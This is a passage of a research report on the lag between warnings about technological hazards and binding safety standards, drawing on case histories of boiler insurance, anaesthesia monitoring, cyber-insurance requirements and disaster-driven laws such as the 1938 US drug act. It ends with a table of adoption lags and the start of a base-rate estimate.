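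Following OWASP's list forward removes that bias, but the result depends on whom a rule must bind to count. Within a year, businesses that handle card data were required to prevent all ten weaknesses in the 2004 edition, while OSHA had issued rules on only nine of NIOSH's 53 hazards after ten years. But no federal rule yet targets SQL injection on websites in general. The card standard was also easier to write than an exposure limit, because it told programmers to prevent ten kinds of mistake without specifying how much protection was enough.

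Contracts explain the card industry's speed reasonably well, because Visa, like the Joint Commission, did not need federal rulemaking. But the response still came six years after the weakness was first described. Somebody had to decide that the problem was worth a contract term, and by then criminals were stealing card data through websites.

Emergency powers explain the 18 days after Colonial but not the nine years before it. OSHA has a similar power, but courts blocked, at least in part, most of the emergency standards it issued from 1971 to 1983. Agencies without such a power can be challenged in court when they try a shortcut. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, calling this an interpretation of existing rules. Three states sued, a court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The next month attackers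 took over a controller at a water authority in Pennsylvania, probably by using its default password.

When a cybersecurity agency has to use ordinary rulemaking, it can be about as slow as OSHA. In March 2022, ten months after Colonial, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA, which had to write the details, proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). By then 31 months had passed since the proposal, compared with OSHA's average of 39 months from proposal to final rule. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. A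 shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security also caused part of the delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

Regulators can also quickly undo rules they made quickly. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers had broken into several American phone companies, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law required carriers to secure their networks. The commission rescinded the ruling that November, under new leadership.

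How many organisations a rule binds may matter as much as its subject. TSA's directives cover about 100 pipeline operators and CISA's orders about 100 agencies, and both bodies already dealt with those organisations. The British and European product laws cover every manufacturer that sells a connected device in their markets, from large electronics firms to small importers, and legislators adopted them seven and eight years after Mirai. OSHA's general standards resemble the product laws, since a single rule on silica or heat has to fit thousands of very different employers.

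## Requirements set by insurers and private standards bodies

Insurers lose money when their customers have accidents, so they have a reason to demand precautions before a government does. American insurers were inspecting factory boilers 41 years before the first state board regulated boilers. More often, insurers set conditions only after a government had acted, or covered a danger for years without setting any.

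### Why an insurer would set safety rules

Insurers collect premiums before they pay claims, so each accident they prevent adds to their profit. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers could sometimes regulate safety better than governments because they are better at collecting the information that standards depend on. In a shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, they add that government regulators aren't paid for performance.

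*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers can use to regulate their customers. An insurer can leave part of each loss with the customer, charge riskier customers more, inspect their premises, refuse to cover anyone who doesn't take a particular precaution, or refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms. Some insurers go further. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but he includes failures as well as successes.

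The main obstacle is moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take less care because someone else will pay for their losses. An insurer's requirements must outweigh that effect to make customers safer than they would be without insurance. To do this well, the insurer needs records of past losses that show which precautions work, and a way to check that customers take them. Checking costs money, so insurers do much more of it for one large policy than for hundreds of small ones.

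Insurers also struggle with slow harms. Workers breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s and sued decades later, too late for higher premiums to change how their employers had behaved. For the same reason, insurers are poorly suited to regulating most of the chemicals on NIOSH's early lists.

### Steam boilers

About 100,000 steam boilers were in service in the United States by 1890, and explosions were common. On 27 April 1865, three boilers exploded on the Mississippi steamship *Sultana*, and more than 1,500 people died, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

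After a disastrous explosion in 1854, English engineers formed an association in Manchester to inspect boilers, and in 1859 a company began to sell insurance along with inspection. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for American actuaries from about 1916, traces the business from there to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866. Hartford's founders saw the insurance mainly as an incentive to inspect, according to Munich Re, which now owns the company.

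Fitch's figures support that description. In Hartford's early years, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 to $60 a year, depending on the steam pressure. Inspection took about half of all premium income. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found about 1.69 million defects, about 184,000 of them dangerous.

Boiler explosions did not become rarer in the first decades. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reports that Hartford counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook, gives 198 explosions for 1887, and the boiler manufacturer Edward Meier counted 2,142 from 1886 to 1896, or about 195 a year. But the number of boilers was growing, so the risk per boiler may well have fallen, even as typical working pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

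Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, noted that only 157 of those explosions happened in cities and towns, although most of the country's steam power was there. Insurance may be one reason, since a Hartford inspector could visit many large city plants in the time it took to reach a few scattered rural ones. Better operators may be another, as Fitch blamed frequent sawmill accidents partly on poor care.

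Private standards followed the inspections. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Hartford developed boiler standards in 1888, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them a year later. The association then asked state legislatures for inspection laws in 1890, 1891, 1892, 1895 and 1896, and failed every time. Legislators thought a law would be too hard on people who used portable boilers on farms and at oil wells. Meier complained that the users who most needed inspection opposed it "most violently".

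The deadlock ended because of a boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, which killed 58 people on 20 March 1905. A Hartford manager told investigators that a defect "impossible to discover" had caused the old reserve boiler to explode, according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). The factory's chief engineer had distrusted the boiler for some time, according to the National Board, an association of government boiler inspectors. In 1907 Massachusetts passed an inspection law, and its new Board of Boiler Rules issued three pages of requirements.

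Other states followed with rules of their own, and a maker who sold across state lines had to satisfy all of them. One campaigner for uniform laws reported seeing a boiler with 22 different stamps on it. In 1911 Meier, by then president of ASME, proposed a single national code. According to Invention & Technology, a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee that wrote it. An insurance engineer also had a seat. The code, which ASME published in 1915, borrowed from Massachusetts, and that state had acted decades after a private insurer.

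The ASME code became law only as each state adopted it. South Carolina, the last state without a boiler law, passed one in May 2005, after 20 bills in 30 years. Companies that used pressure vessels (tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure) had opposed the earlier bills, and the one that passed left those vessels out. Massachusetts got its boiler law 41 years after Hartford's first inspections, and South Carolina got its law 139 years after them.

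### Monitoring patients under anaesthesia

Patients under general anaesthetic often can't breathe for themselves. If a doctor puts the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe and doesn't notice, the patient can die within minutes. In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3% of the doctors at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts, according to APSF, a foundation that promotes safer anaesthesia.

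Harvard insured itself against malpractice, and its insurance arm began to ask how many anaesthesia accidents were preventable. Those questions led the anaesthesia department to set up a committee, according to *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987). The resulting standards took effect in mid-1985 and were compulsory at all nine Harvard hospitals. They required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), the committee's published account, reports that the committee expected resistance but met none, and that it hoped for a slower rise in malpractice claims and premiums.

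The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) moved almost as quickly. John Eichhorn, a member of the Harvard group, was secretary of a new ASA committee and showed it the Harvard standards before they were in print. The committee also studied malpractice files from Harvard's insurer and from Washington State. The ASA adopted its own standards in October 1986, about 15 months after Harvard (Eichhorn, 1987, in *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*). It could not fine doctors who ignored them, but a patient's lawyer could now cite a formal standard in court. Some malpractice insurers later gave discounts to anaesthetists who agreed to use particular monitors.

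Anaesthesia has become much safer since then. Deaths among healthy patients may have fallen as much as tenfold from the early 1980s, to about one in 400,000. It is harder to say how much of this came from the standards. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, part of a government-funded evidence review, describes Eichhorn's study of more than a million operations at the Harvard hospitals from 1976 to 1988. He found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia, only one of them after the standards were introduced.

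The drop from ten accidents before the standards to one after could be due to chance, because the later period was only about three years long. If the risk and the number of patients had stayed the same, about three of the eleven accidents would be expected in that period, and the chance of seeing one or none would be roughly one in six. During the same years, hospitals were also buying devices that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath, so even a larger study of this kind could not have separated the effect of the standards from that of the new equipment.

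The case is better evidence about speed. Harvard's insurer belonged to the hospitals it covered, and Harvard had years of claims in one place and authority over the doctors. Trout finds that most successful examples of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, and Harvard's arrangement was close to a mutual.

### Multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. A criminal who has stolen only the password can't get in.

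American insurers began to sell cover for data breaches after California passed the first breach notification law in 2002, which led to lawsuits from people whose data had leaked. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to discuss how to expand this market. Officials expected insurers to require good security and update their requirements every year, whereas a regulation could take many years. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe this expectation in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* and argue that it was not met.

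For most of the next decade insurers asked for little. Then ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers raised prices sharply and became more selective. By October 2021 "virtually every insurer" demanded multi-factor login, according to PropertyCasualty360's *For cyber insurance, it's MFA or the highway* (2021). *Cyber Liability Underwriting a Work in Progress*, from the insurance broker RPS, also says that nearly all insurers added the requirement in 2021. Many refused to renew policies without it, while others capped or excluded ransomware losses. The requirement affected a large share of businesses, since 47% of insurance clients had cyber cover in 2020, up from 26% in 2016 (Information Age's *Ransomware threatens cyberinsurers*, citing GAO).

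The insurers therefore acted one to two years after the surge in claims, a shorter lag than for nearly all the public rules in this record. They still acted later than Visa, whose card security standard had required a second factor for remote access to merchants' networks since 2004, and New York's financial regulator, which imposed a similar requirement on banks and insurance companies in a 2017 rule.

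Sources disagree on whether insurers' multi-factor login requirement reduced losses. Research from Microsoft and Google, cited by PropertyCasualty360, suggests that multi-factor login blocks over 99% of attempts to take over accounts. Insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims, also returned to their earlier level after 2021. But premiums had risen steeply, which lowers the loss ratio even if attacks continue at the same rate. Trout attributes the surge and its end mostly to the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making multi-factor login standard, but it dates their influence to the 2010s. According to the broker's report, most insurers only began asking for it several years later.

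Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can verify whether companies meet their requirements. Most insurers rely on long questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor login even if it forgot to enable it on some old accounts. Some insurers now scan customers' networks from outside, but a scan would probably miss the same accounts. Most insurers also set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so a firm that improves its security pays about the same as before. On this evidence, insurers got many firms to adopt one well-known precaution but did little to reward anything beyond it.

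### Cases where insurers did not lead

With steamboats, locomotives and nuclear power plants, the government acted first.

| Hazard | Insurers' or profession's requirement | Government requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | – | 1852, with penalties for falsely stamped plates from 1872 |
| Factory boilers | Inspections from 1866 | Massachusetts, 1907 |
| Locomotive boilers | Mostly uninsured | Federal inspection, 1911 |
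| Nuclear power plants | Insurers' pool, from 1957 | Federal licences, before the pool |
| Anaesthesia monitoring | Harvard, 1985; ASA, 1986 | None at the time |
| Multi-factor login | Nearly all cyber insurers, 2021 | New York financial firms, 2017 |

Steamboats carried the public across state lines, and Congress acted on them 14 years before the insurer Hartford was founded. Meier calculated that steamboat travel was 17 times safer by the 1880s than just before the Civil War, and credited federal inspection. His comparison omits 1861 to 1867, so it excludes the *Sultana* explosion. Fitch found that locomotive explosions fell within a few years of the federal rules, and thought insurance had played almost no part in the decline.

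Nuclear insurers became effective inspectors only after Congress intervened. Utilities would not build plants without affordable cover, and insurers would not sell it. A 1957 law made cover compulsory, limited what insurers could lose and promised government money beyond that. The insurers formed a pool, hired nuclear engineers, and now charge each plant according to its inspection results. Trout cites a 1981 study that used their premiums to infer that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's estimate was once in 20,000 years. A review of incidents in 1992 found the insurers' figure more accurate.

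Insurers handled terrorism much worse. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge and without special conditions, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The price never rewarded an airport for better security. Insurers are now withdrawing from AI risks in a similar way. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state commissioners have approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage.

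Studies of insurance and safety elsewhere give mixed results. Trout cites research finding that American drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts were safer to begin with and became about 30% safer still. Insurance against large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to reduce them, while insurance against frequent minor pollution sometimes makes it worse. Comparisons of states with different car insurance systems find no clear difference in accidents.

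Liability insurers can also save money by making lawsuits against their customers harder to win. Schwarcz and Wolff say that cyber insurers may avoid collecting details of an attack because the customer's opponents could obtain them in court. Insurers that do this also lose data they would need to work out which precautions prevent attacks.

### How a voluntary code becomes law

The inspectors' association publishes a model boiler law because, in its view, guidelines "do little to protect the public" unless the law makes them compulsory (National Board). Laws and rules usually make a private code compulsory by citing it by name, which lawyers call incorporation by reference.

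Under current Massachusetts law, the state's boiler board may write its own rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization" (Massachusetts Legislature's *Duties of board of boiler rules*), and the rules have the force of law once officials file them with the state secretary. South Carolina's 2005 act cites the ASME code directly and sets fines of up to $5,000 for each violation. It also accepts an insurance certificate as proof of inspection, so insurers largely pay for the state's inspections. Alaska also accepts insurers' inspections in place of its own, and requires insurers to report any boiler whose coverage they suspend because it is dangerous.

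Citing a code saves the government a great deal of work. According to ASME, its first code had 114 small pages, the 2001 edition had over 16,000, and more than 800 volunteers maintain it. A state labour department would struggle to write a document of that size itself. By ASME's count, 49 states and every Canadian province have adopted at least part of the code.

Adopting a private committee's code as law gives power to whoever sits on the committee, often including firms that sell the equipment. In 1914 the Philadelphia boiler engineer John C. Parker accused ASME of underhand dealings and of trying to sabotage his company through the code. Legislatures can limit the committee's power by keeping a public board between it and the law, as Massachusetts does, though this adds a step.

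A law that cites a single edition of a code also freezes the requirements, because later improvements are voluntary until someone amends the law. The National Board's summary of state rules showed Alabama using the 2017 edition of the ASME code in January 2022 and Alaska using the 2013 edition that November, although a 2021 edition was out. Alberta avoids this by adopting each new edition automatically, which lets a private committee change the law. OSHA's 1971 exposure limits, many of which came from private bodies, are frozen in much the same way.

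## What disasters do to the lag

Massachusetts passed its boiler law after an explosion at a shoe factory, and the US government imposed binding requirements on pipeline operators within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack. Political scientists call such disasters focusing events, a term Birkland's *After Disaster* uses for sudden calamities that draw the attention of citizens and policymakers to a problem and often lead them to press for solutions. A focusing event may lead to nothing, but a disaster counts as a trigger event only if a rule advances afterwards.

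### From disaster to rule

In the political scientist John Kingdon's theory, policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics briefly coincide. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, a focusing event can create this opportunity by revealing a harm and mobilising people to address it. The event leads to a binding standard only if four conditions are met.

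A disaster must first attract attention. Most voters have little reason to study unlikely accidents, while the firms that would pay for precautions follow legislation closely. News coverage narrows that gap in attention for a while. Among Americans polled, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57% a month before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 to 46% a month after it.

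Somebody must then have a proposal ready, because drafting and negotiating one can take years. The House and Senate had been deadlocked over a national law on liability for oil spills since 1975. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and the president signed such a law in August 1990.

The proposal must also reach a body that can issue binding rules. The Chemical Safety Board can only recommend rules, so it could not issue a dust standard itself after the Imperial Sugar explosion.

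Finally, that body must act before interest fades. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, counted *New York Times* articles about several disasters and found that coverage had fallen to nothing about three years after each. Three Mile Island was mentioned 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, but only three times in 1987 and 1988. OSHA takes nearly eight years on average to issue a significant rule, so a rule it starts after a disaster will usually be unfinished when the public loses interest.

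Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects depended heavily on who was organised to use them. Scientists and engineers had formed a community that could use each earthquake to argue for safer building, but no comparable community existed for hurricanes. Disasters may also attract less attention than they used to. Researchers compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and found significantly less interest during and after it. But six storms per period is a small sample, and search interest is only weak evidence about legislation.

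Kahn also tested whether disasters change how legislators vote. He used 380 environmental measures that the House of Representatives voted on between 1973 and 2002, listed by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group. Fifteen followed one of five disasters: Three Mile Island, *Exxon Valdez*, the buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the Chernobyl reactor explosion. Kahn compared each member's votes on these with the same member's votes on other environmental measures in the same year. On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the measures that followed a disaster.

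Kahn's explanation is that environmentalists used the disasters to ask for more. The average sponsor of a disaster-linked measure took the environmental side in 73% of votes, compared with 57% for sponsors of other measures. The explanation is plausible, but the League mostly leaves out votes on which nearly everyone agrees, and disasters probably have the most effect on those. After *Exxon Valdez*, for example, the House passed its oil-spill liability bill by 375 votes to 5. Kahn's result therefore applies more to contested proposals than to disaster laws in general.

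### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) write that scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event stirs up the public, and elected officials respond. Carpenter and Sin examined the account through one of its standard examples, the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938.

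In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. The company had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and had checked the result only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. On 11 October the American Medical Association received reports of deaths in Tulsa, Oklahoma. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal, so the FDA had grounds to recover the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The FDA recovered over 234 of the 240 gallons.

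A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been in Congress since 12 June 1933. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first version, describes its progress in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The Senate passed a bill in 1935, but the House rejected a compromise by 190 votes to 70 in June 1936, mainly because members wanted another agency to police advertising. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it when people began to die.

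President Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports. Ballentine, who wrote for the FDA's magazine, concludes that the deaths hastened it. Cavers thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass. The deaths clearly did not end the opposition. In March 1938, the FDA still lost its fight for control of advertising. As late as June, the House passed a version that would have let any federal district court suspend the FDA's regulations, largely to please apple growers who objected to limits on pesticide residues. The Secretary of Agriculture had warned that keeping the 1906 law would be better. Negotiators from the two houses softened the clause a few days before final passage.

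The deaths had a clearer effect on the law's content than on when it passed. The original drafters had kept the existing system, in which the FDA acted after a violation, and Cavers believed that anything like licensing would have been politically impossible. He doubted that any of the bills introduced before the disaster would have prevented it. After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to stop companies selling new drugs without evidence of safety, and Congress added a version of it to the main law. That section took effect immediately, while most of the law took effect a year later.

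There is less evidence for the public outcry in the standard story. Newspapers and radio stations warned people about the elixir, but Cavers found only one front-page story about the bill in the *New York Times* in five years, which covered a disturbance in the Senate gallery in 1935. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Congress asked the Secretary of Agriculture for a report on the deaths, and MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from a British body that defends doctors, credits that report with getting the bill redrafted. In this case, attention from officials and a few legislators seems to have been enough to get the law passed.

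### Vinyl chloride

On 27 September 1971 a 37-year-old man who had worked at B.F. Goodrich's plastics plant in Louisville, Kentucky, died of angiosarcoma of the liver. No more than 20 or 30 Americans a year get this cancer, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*. On 22 January 1974 Goodrich told NIOSH that several of its workers had died of the disease, and OSHA learned of the deaths the same day.

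The plant made plastic from vinyl chloride gas, for which OSHA's limit was 500 parts per million (ppm) of air. At a hearing on 15 February, OSHA heard that the Italian scientist Cesare Maltoni had found the same cancer in rats that breathed half that concentration. On 5 April, 73 days after Goodrich's report, OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 ppm, which gave it six months to issue a permanent standard. OSHA's *Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) appeared on 4 October, one day before the deadline, and set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours. A federal appeals court upheld the standard on 31 January 1975, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975) records.

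OSHA had not acted on earlier evidence. Researchers had known for several years that vinyl chloride could damage workers' livers and the bones of their hands. In 1971 an Italian team reported that rats developed tumours after breathing very high concentrations. In July 1973 the chemical manufacturers' association told NIOSH about preliminary European results that also showed tumours in animals. Nobody had yet reported a case in a worker, and the 500 ppm limit stayed in place for six more months, until Goodrich came forward.

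OSHA was unusually well placed to act quickly. The cancer was so rare that several cases at one plant were hard to dismiss, animal studies were already under way, and the agency could bind employers before finishing the normal procedure. Acting that quickly would be harder for OSHA today, after the Supreme Court's benzene decision and the agency's court defeats over other emergency standards.

### Bhopal, Phillips and the process safety rule

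On 3 December 1984 a plant owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary in Bhopal leaked thousands of gallons of toxic gas. More than 2,000 people had died by the time the leak stopped. In October 1986, 22 months later, Congress required American plants to disclose their toxic releases and help local officials plan for emergencies. That same month, OSHA began formal work on a rule to prevent such accidents.

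An explosion at Phillips Petroleum's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers on 23 October 1989, before OSHA had proposed a process safety rule. OSHA published a proposal nine months later and the final rule on 24 February 1992. The rule requires plants that handle large amounts of listed chemicals to work out what could go wrong, maintain critical equipment, train workers and investigate incidents.

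The rule took 7.2 years from Bhopal, 5.3 years from the start of OSHA's work and 2.3 years from Phillips. OSHA had finished more than a third of its 58 significant standards within five years, so 5.3 years is not remarkable and doesn't show that Phillips rescued a stalled rule. OSHA took 45 months to reach a proposal, against an average of 54, and 19 months from there to the final rule, against an average of 39. Most of the time saved was in the second stage, but by then Congress had also set a deadline, which OSHA missed by three months. The explosion may well have prompted Congress to set the deadline, but the effects of the two can't be separated using the dates alone.

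### Disasters that no rule followed

The sulfanilamide elixir followed other drug disasters in the 1930s. The FDA's head, Walter Campbell, pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people for years and that cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. Neither led to a new law, which is partly why these poisonings are much less famous than the elixir.

Three Mile Island is a mixed case. In June 1979, less than three months after the accident, the House rejected by 235 votes to 147 a measure to block operating licences for nuclear plants in states without an approved evacuation plan. In November it rejected a six-month halt to construction permits by 254 to 135, but adopted a requirement that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report which plants complied with safety rules. The commission, which already had power over the plants, paused new construction permits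 on its own and later tightened its requirements on emergencies and training. Counting only acts of Congress would miss most of the response.

*Policy Shock*, a recent collection of case studies, covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes and the regulation that followed them in the United States, Europe and Japan. In its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases in which some change typically did follow, because they wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does. They suggest that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change. They also note that no crisis preceded the 1990 programme to reduce acid rain.

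Their choice suits their question, but it means the book can't be used to estimate the share of disasters that lead to rules. Birkland's comparison comes closer because he started from types of event. A proper estimate would need a list of disasters compiled without regard to what happened next, similar to the records of warnings in NIOSH's documents and ECRI's lists. None of these works contains such a list for technology hazards in general.

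### Two ways to count

| Standard | Earlier warning or attempt | Disaster | Adopted | Years from warning | Years from disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | First bill, June 1933 | Elixir deaths, October 1937 | June 1938 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Vinyl chloride limit | Rat study, 1971 | Worker cancers reported, January 1974 | October 1974 | about 3 | 0.7 |
| US oil spill law | Deadlock begins, 1975 | *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | August 1990 | about 15 | 1.4 |
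| Process safety rule | Bhopal, December 1984 | Phillips, October 1989 | February 1992 | 7.2 | 2.3 |

All four standards arrived within two and a half years of the relevant disaster. They took about three to fifteen years from the earlier warning, and a search for still earlier warnings would lengthen some of these lags.

Besides the missing failures, the short figures have a second bias, because anyone who looks backwards from a rule will tend to pick the most recent disaster as its cause. If serious accidents happened at random about once every two years in some industry, the average rule would come about two years after the latest one, even if accidents had no effect on regulators. The table lists Bhopal as a warning only because Phillips came later. Without Phillips, Bhopal would be the disaster, and the short lag would be seven years.

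The vinyl chloride and drug cases are stronger evidence that a disaster mattered, because each standard dealt with the specific problem and officials cited the deaths when they acted. The oil spill law was deadlocked for fourteen years before the spill and adopted seventeen months after it, so coincidence is unlikely.

### Would a warning shot bring quick regulation?

In debates about AI and other new technologies, a "warning shot" is an event that does limited harm but shows that a technology could do much more. Some people expect one to bring regulation quickly enough to prevent something worse.

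The best precedent is probably thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. The FDA had not approved it, and Ballentine credits the new-drug section of the 1938 law with sparing the country a disaster on the scale of Germany's. The drug's German maker withdrew it in November 1961, and Congress passed a pending drug bill in October 1962, so harm abroad was enough to get a US law within a year. However, the law's best-known change was to require makers to prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was safety.

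Bhopal is a counterexample. The disaster killed thousands of people in another country, at a plant linked to an American company, and was a clear warning of the danger to American chemical workers. It led to disclosure and planning duties fairly quickly, but the accident-prevention rule took seven years, and the 23 Phillips workers died while OSHA was still preparing its proposal.

An event with few or no victims may have even less effect. In 2008, researchers showed that the danger was real by taking control of an implanted defibrillator without hurting anyone, and a law followed more than fourteen years later. The deaths of several workers led OSHA to tighten its vinyl chloride limit, which evidence of tumours in animals had not done.

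Predicting that a warning shot would bring a rule within a year requires estimating both how likely any rule is to follow and how long successful rules take. The famous cases are evidence only for the second estimate. They also suggest that preparation shortens the delay, since Congress had bills in hand in 1937, 1961 and 1989, and OSHA had an emergency power in 1974. A government with neither a draft rule nor a body able to issue it would have to create both while attention lasted.

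Speed can also come at the expense of substance. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010 killed 11 rig workers and spilled several million barrels of oil. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan asks whether the US response was effective change or symbolic action, which can leave people wrongly believing that the underlying problems are solved. The Interior Department issued emergency drilling rules in October 2010, but its fuller rule on keeping wells under control came in April 2016, six years after the explosion.

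## Combining the cases into a base rate

Of the 20 hazards in the table below, 13 had a binding standard of some kind within ten years of a warning, compared with nine of the 53 in NIOSH's early documents. Both sets include hazards that still have no binding standard, so estimating a base rate from them requires methods for censored data.

The table lists each hazard once, in order of lag, and counts only standards that apply across a whole country. The lag for default passwords therefore runs to Britain's 2023 regulations, not California's 2018 law. A plus sign marks a hazard that still had no standard when observation ended at the start of December 2026, so only its minimum lag is known. For CT scans and painkiller pumps, the date is when the Joint Commission's requirement took effect.

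| Hazard | Named | First binding standard of any kind | Lag in years | First national law or agency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital alarms | Nov 2010, ECRI | Joint Commission goal, June 2013 | 2.6 | None in 16.1 years |
| Defibrillator failures | Nov 2010, ECRI | FDA order, early 2015 | 4.2 | The same |
| Grain dust | Sept 1983, NIOSH | OSHA rule, Dec 1987 | 4.3 | The same |
| CT radiation doses | Nov 2010, ECRI | Joint Commission requirements, July 2015 | 4.7 | None in 16.1 years |
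| Untested medicines | June 1933, bill in Congress | Drug law, June 1938 | 5.0 | The same |
| Surgical fires | Nov 2010, ECRI | Medicare rule, May 2016 | 5.5 | The same |
| Unsafe medical devices | 1970, government panel | Device law, May 1976 | about 6 | The same |
| SQL injection | Dec 1998, *Phrack* | Card industry standard, Dec 2004 | 6.0 | None in 27.9 years |
| Contaminated endoscopes | Nov 2010, ECRI | Law on cleaning instructions, Dec 2016 | 6.1 | The same |
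| Chemical plant accidents | Dec 1984, Bhopal | OSHA rule, Feb 1992 | 7.2 | The same |
| Painkiller pumps | Nov 2010, ECRI | Joint Commission requirement, Jan 2018 | 7.2 | None in 16.1 years |
| Attacks on pipelines | April 2012, Homeland Security newsletter | TSA directive, May 2021 | 9.1 | The same |
| Faulty device software | Feb 1987, FDA finding on the Therac-25 | FDA rule, Oct 1996 | 9.7 | The same |
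| Hackable implants | May 2008, university study | Law, Dec 2022 | 14.6 | The same |
| Oil spills | 1975, bills in Congress | Oil spill law, Aug 1990 | about 15 | The same |
| Radiotherapy dose errors | Nov 2010, ECRI | None | 16.1+ | None |
| Health IT failures | Nov 2010, ECRI | None | 16.1+ | None |
| Tubing misconnections | Nov 2010, ECRI | None | 16.1+ | None |
| Default passwords | Dec 2004, Visa | UK regulations, Sept 2023 | 18.7 | The same |
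| Combustible dust | 2006, Chemical Safety Board | None | 20+ | None |

Some starting points are loose. The Bhopal row starts from a disaster rather than a publication, and the oil spill row starts in 1975, when the House and Senate first deadlocked over the issue. The default-password row counts only duties on manufacturers, because Visa's 2004 standard already required shops to change default passwords. The table omits boilers, anaesthesia monitoring and multi-factor login because their histories start with accidents or insurance claims rather than a dated warning. NIOSH's 53 documents form a separate set because they would outnumber everything else in the table.

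### The yearly adoption rate

The simplest estimate of the yearly adoption rate, r, is the number of standards adopted divided by the total years that hazards went without a standard after being named, including hazards that still have none. If r stays constant, the chance that a hazard gets a standard within T years is 1 − exp(−rT).

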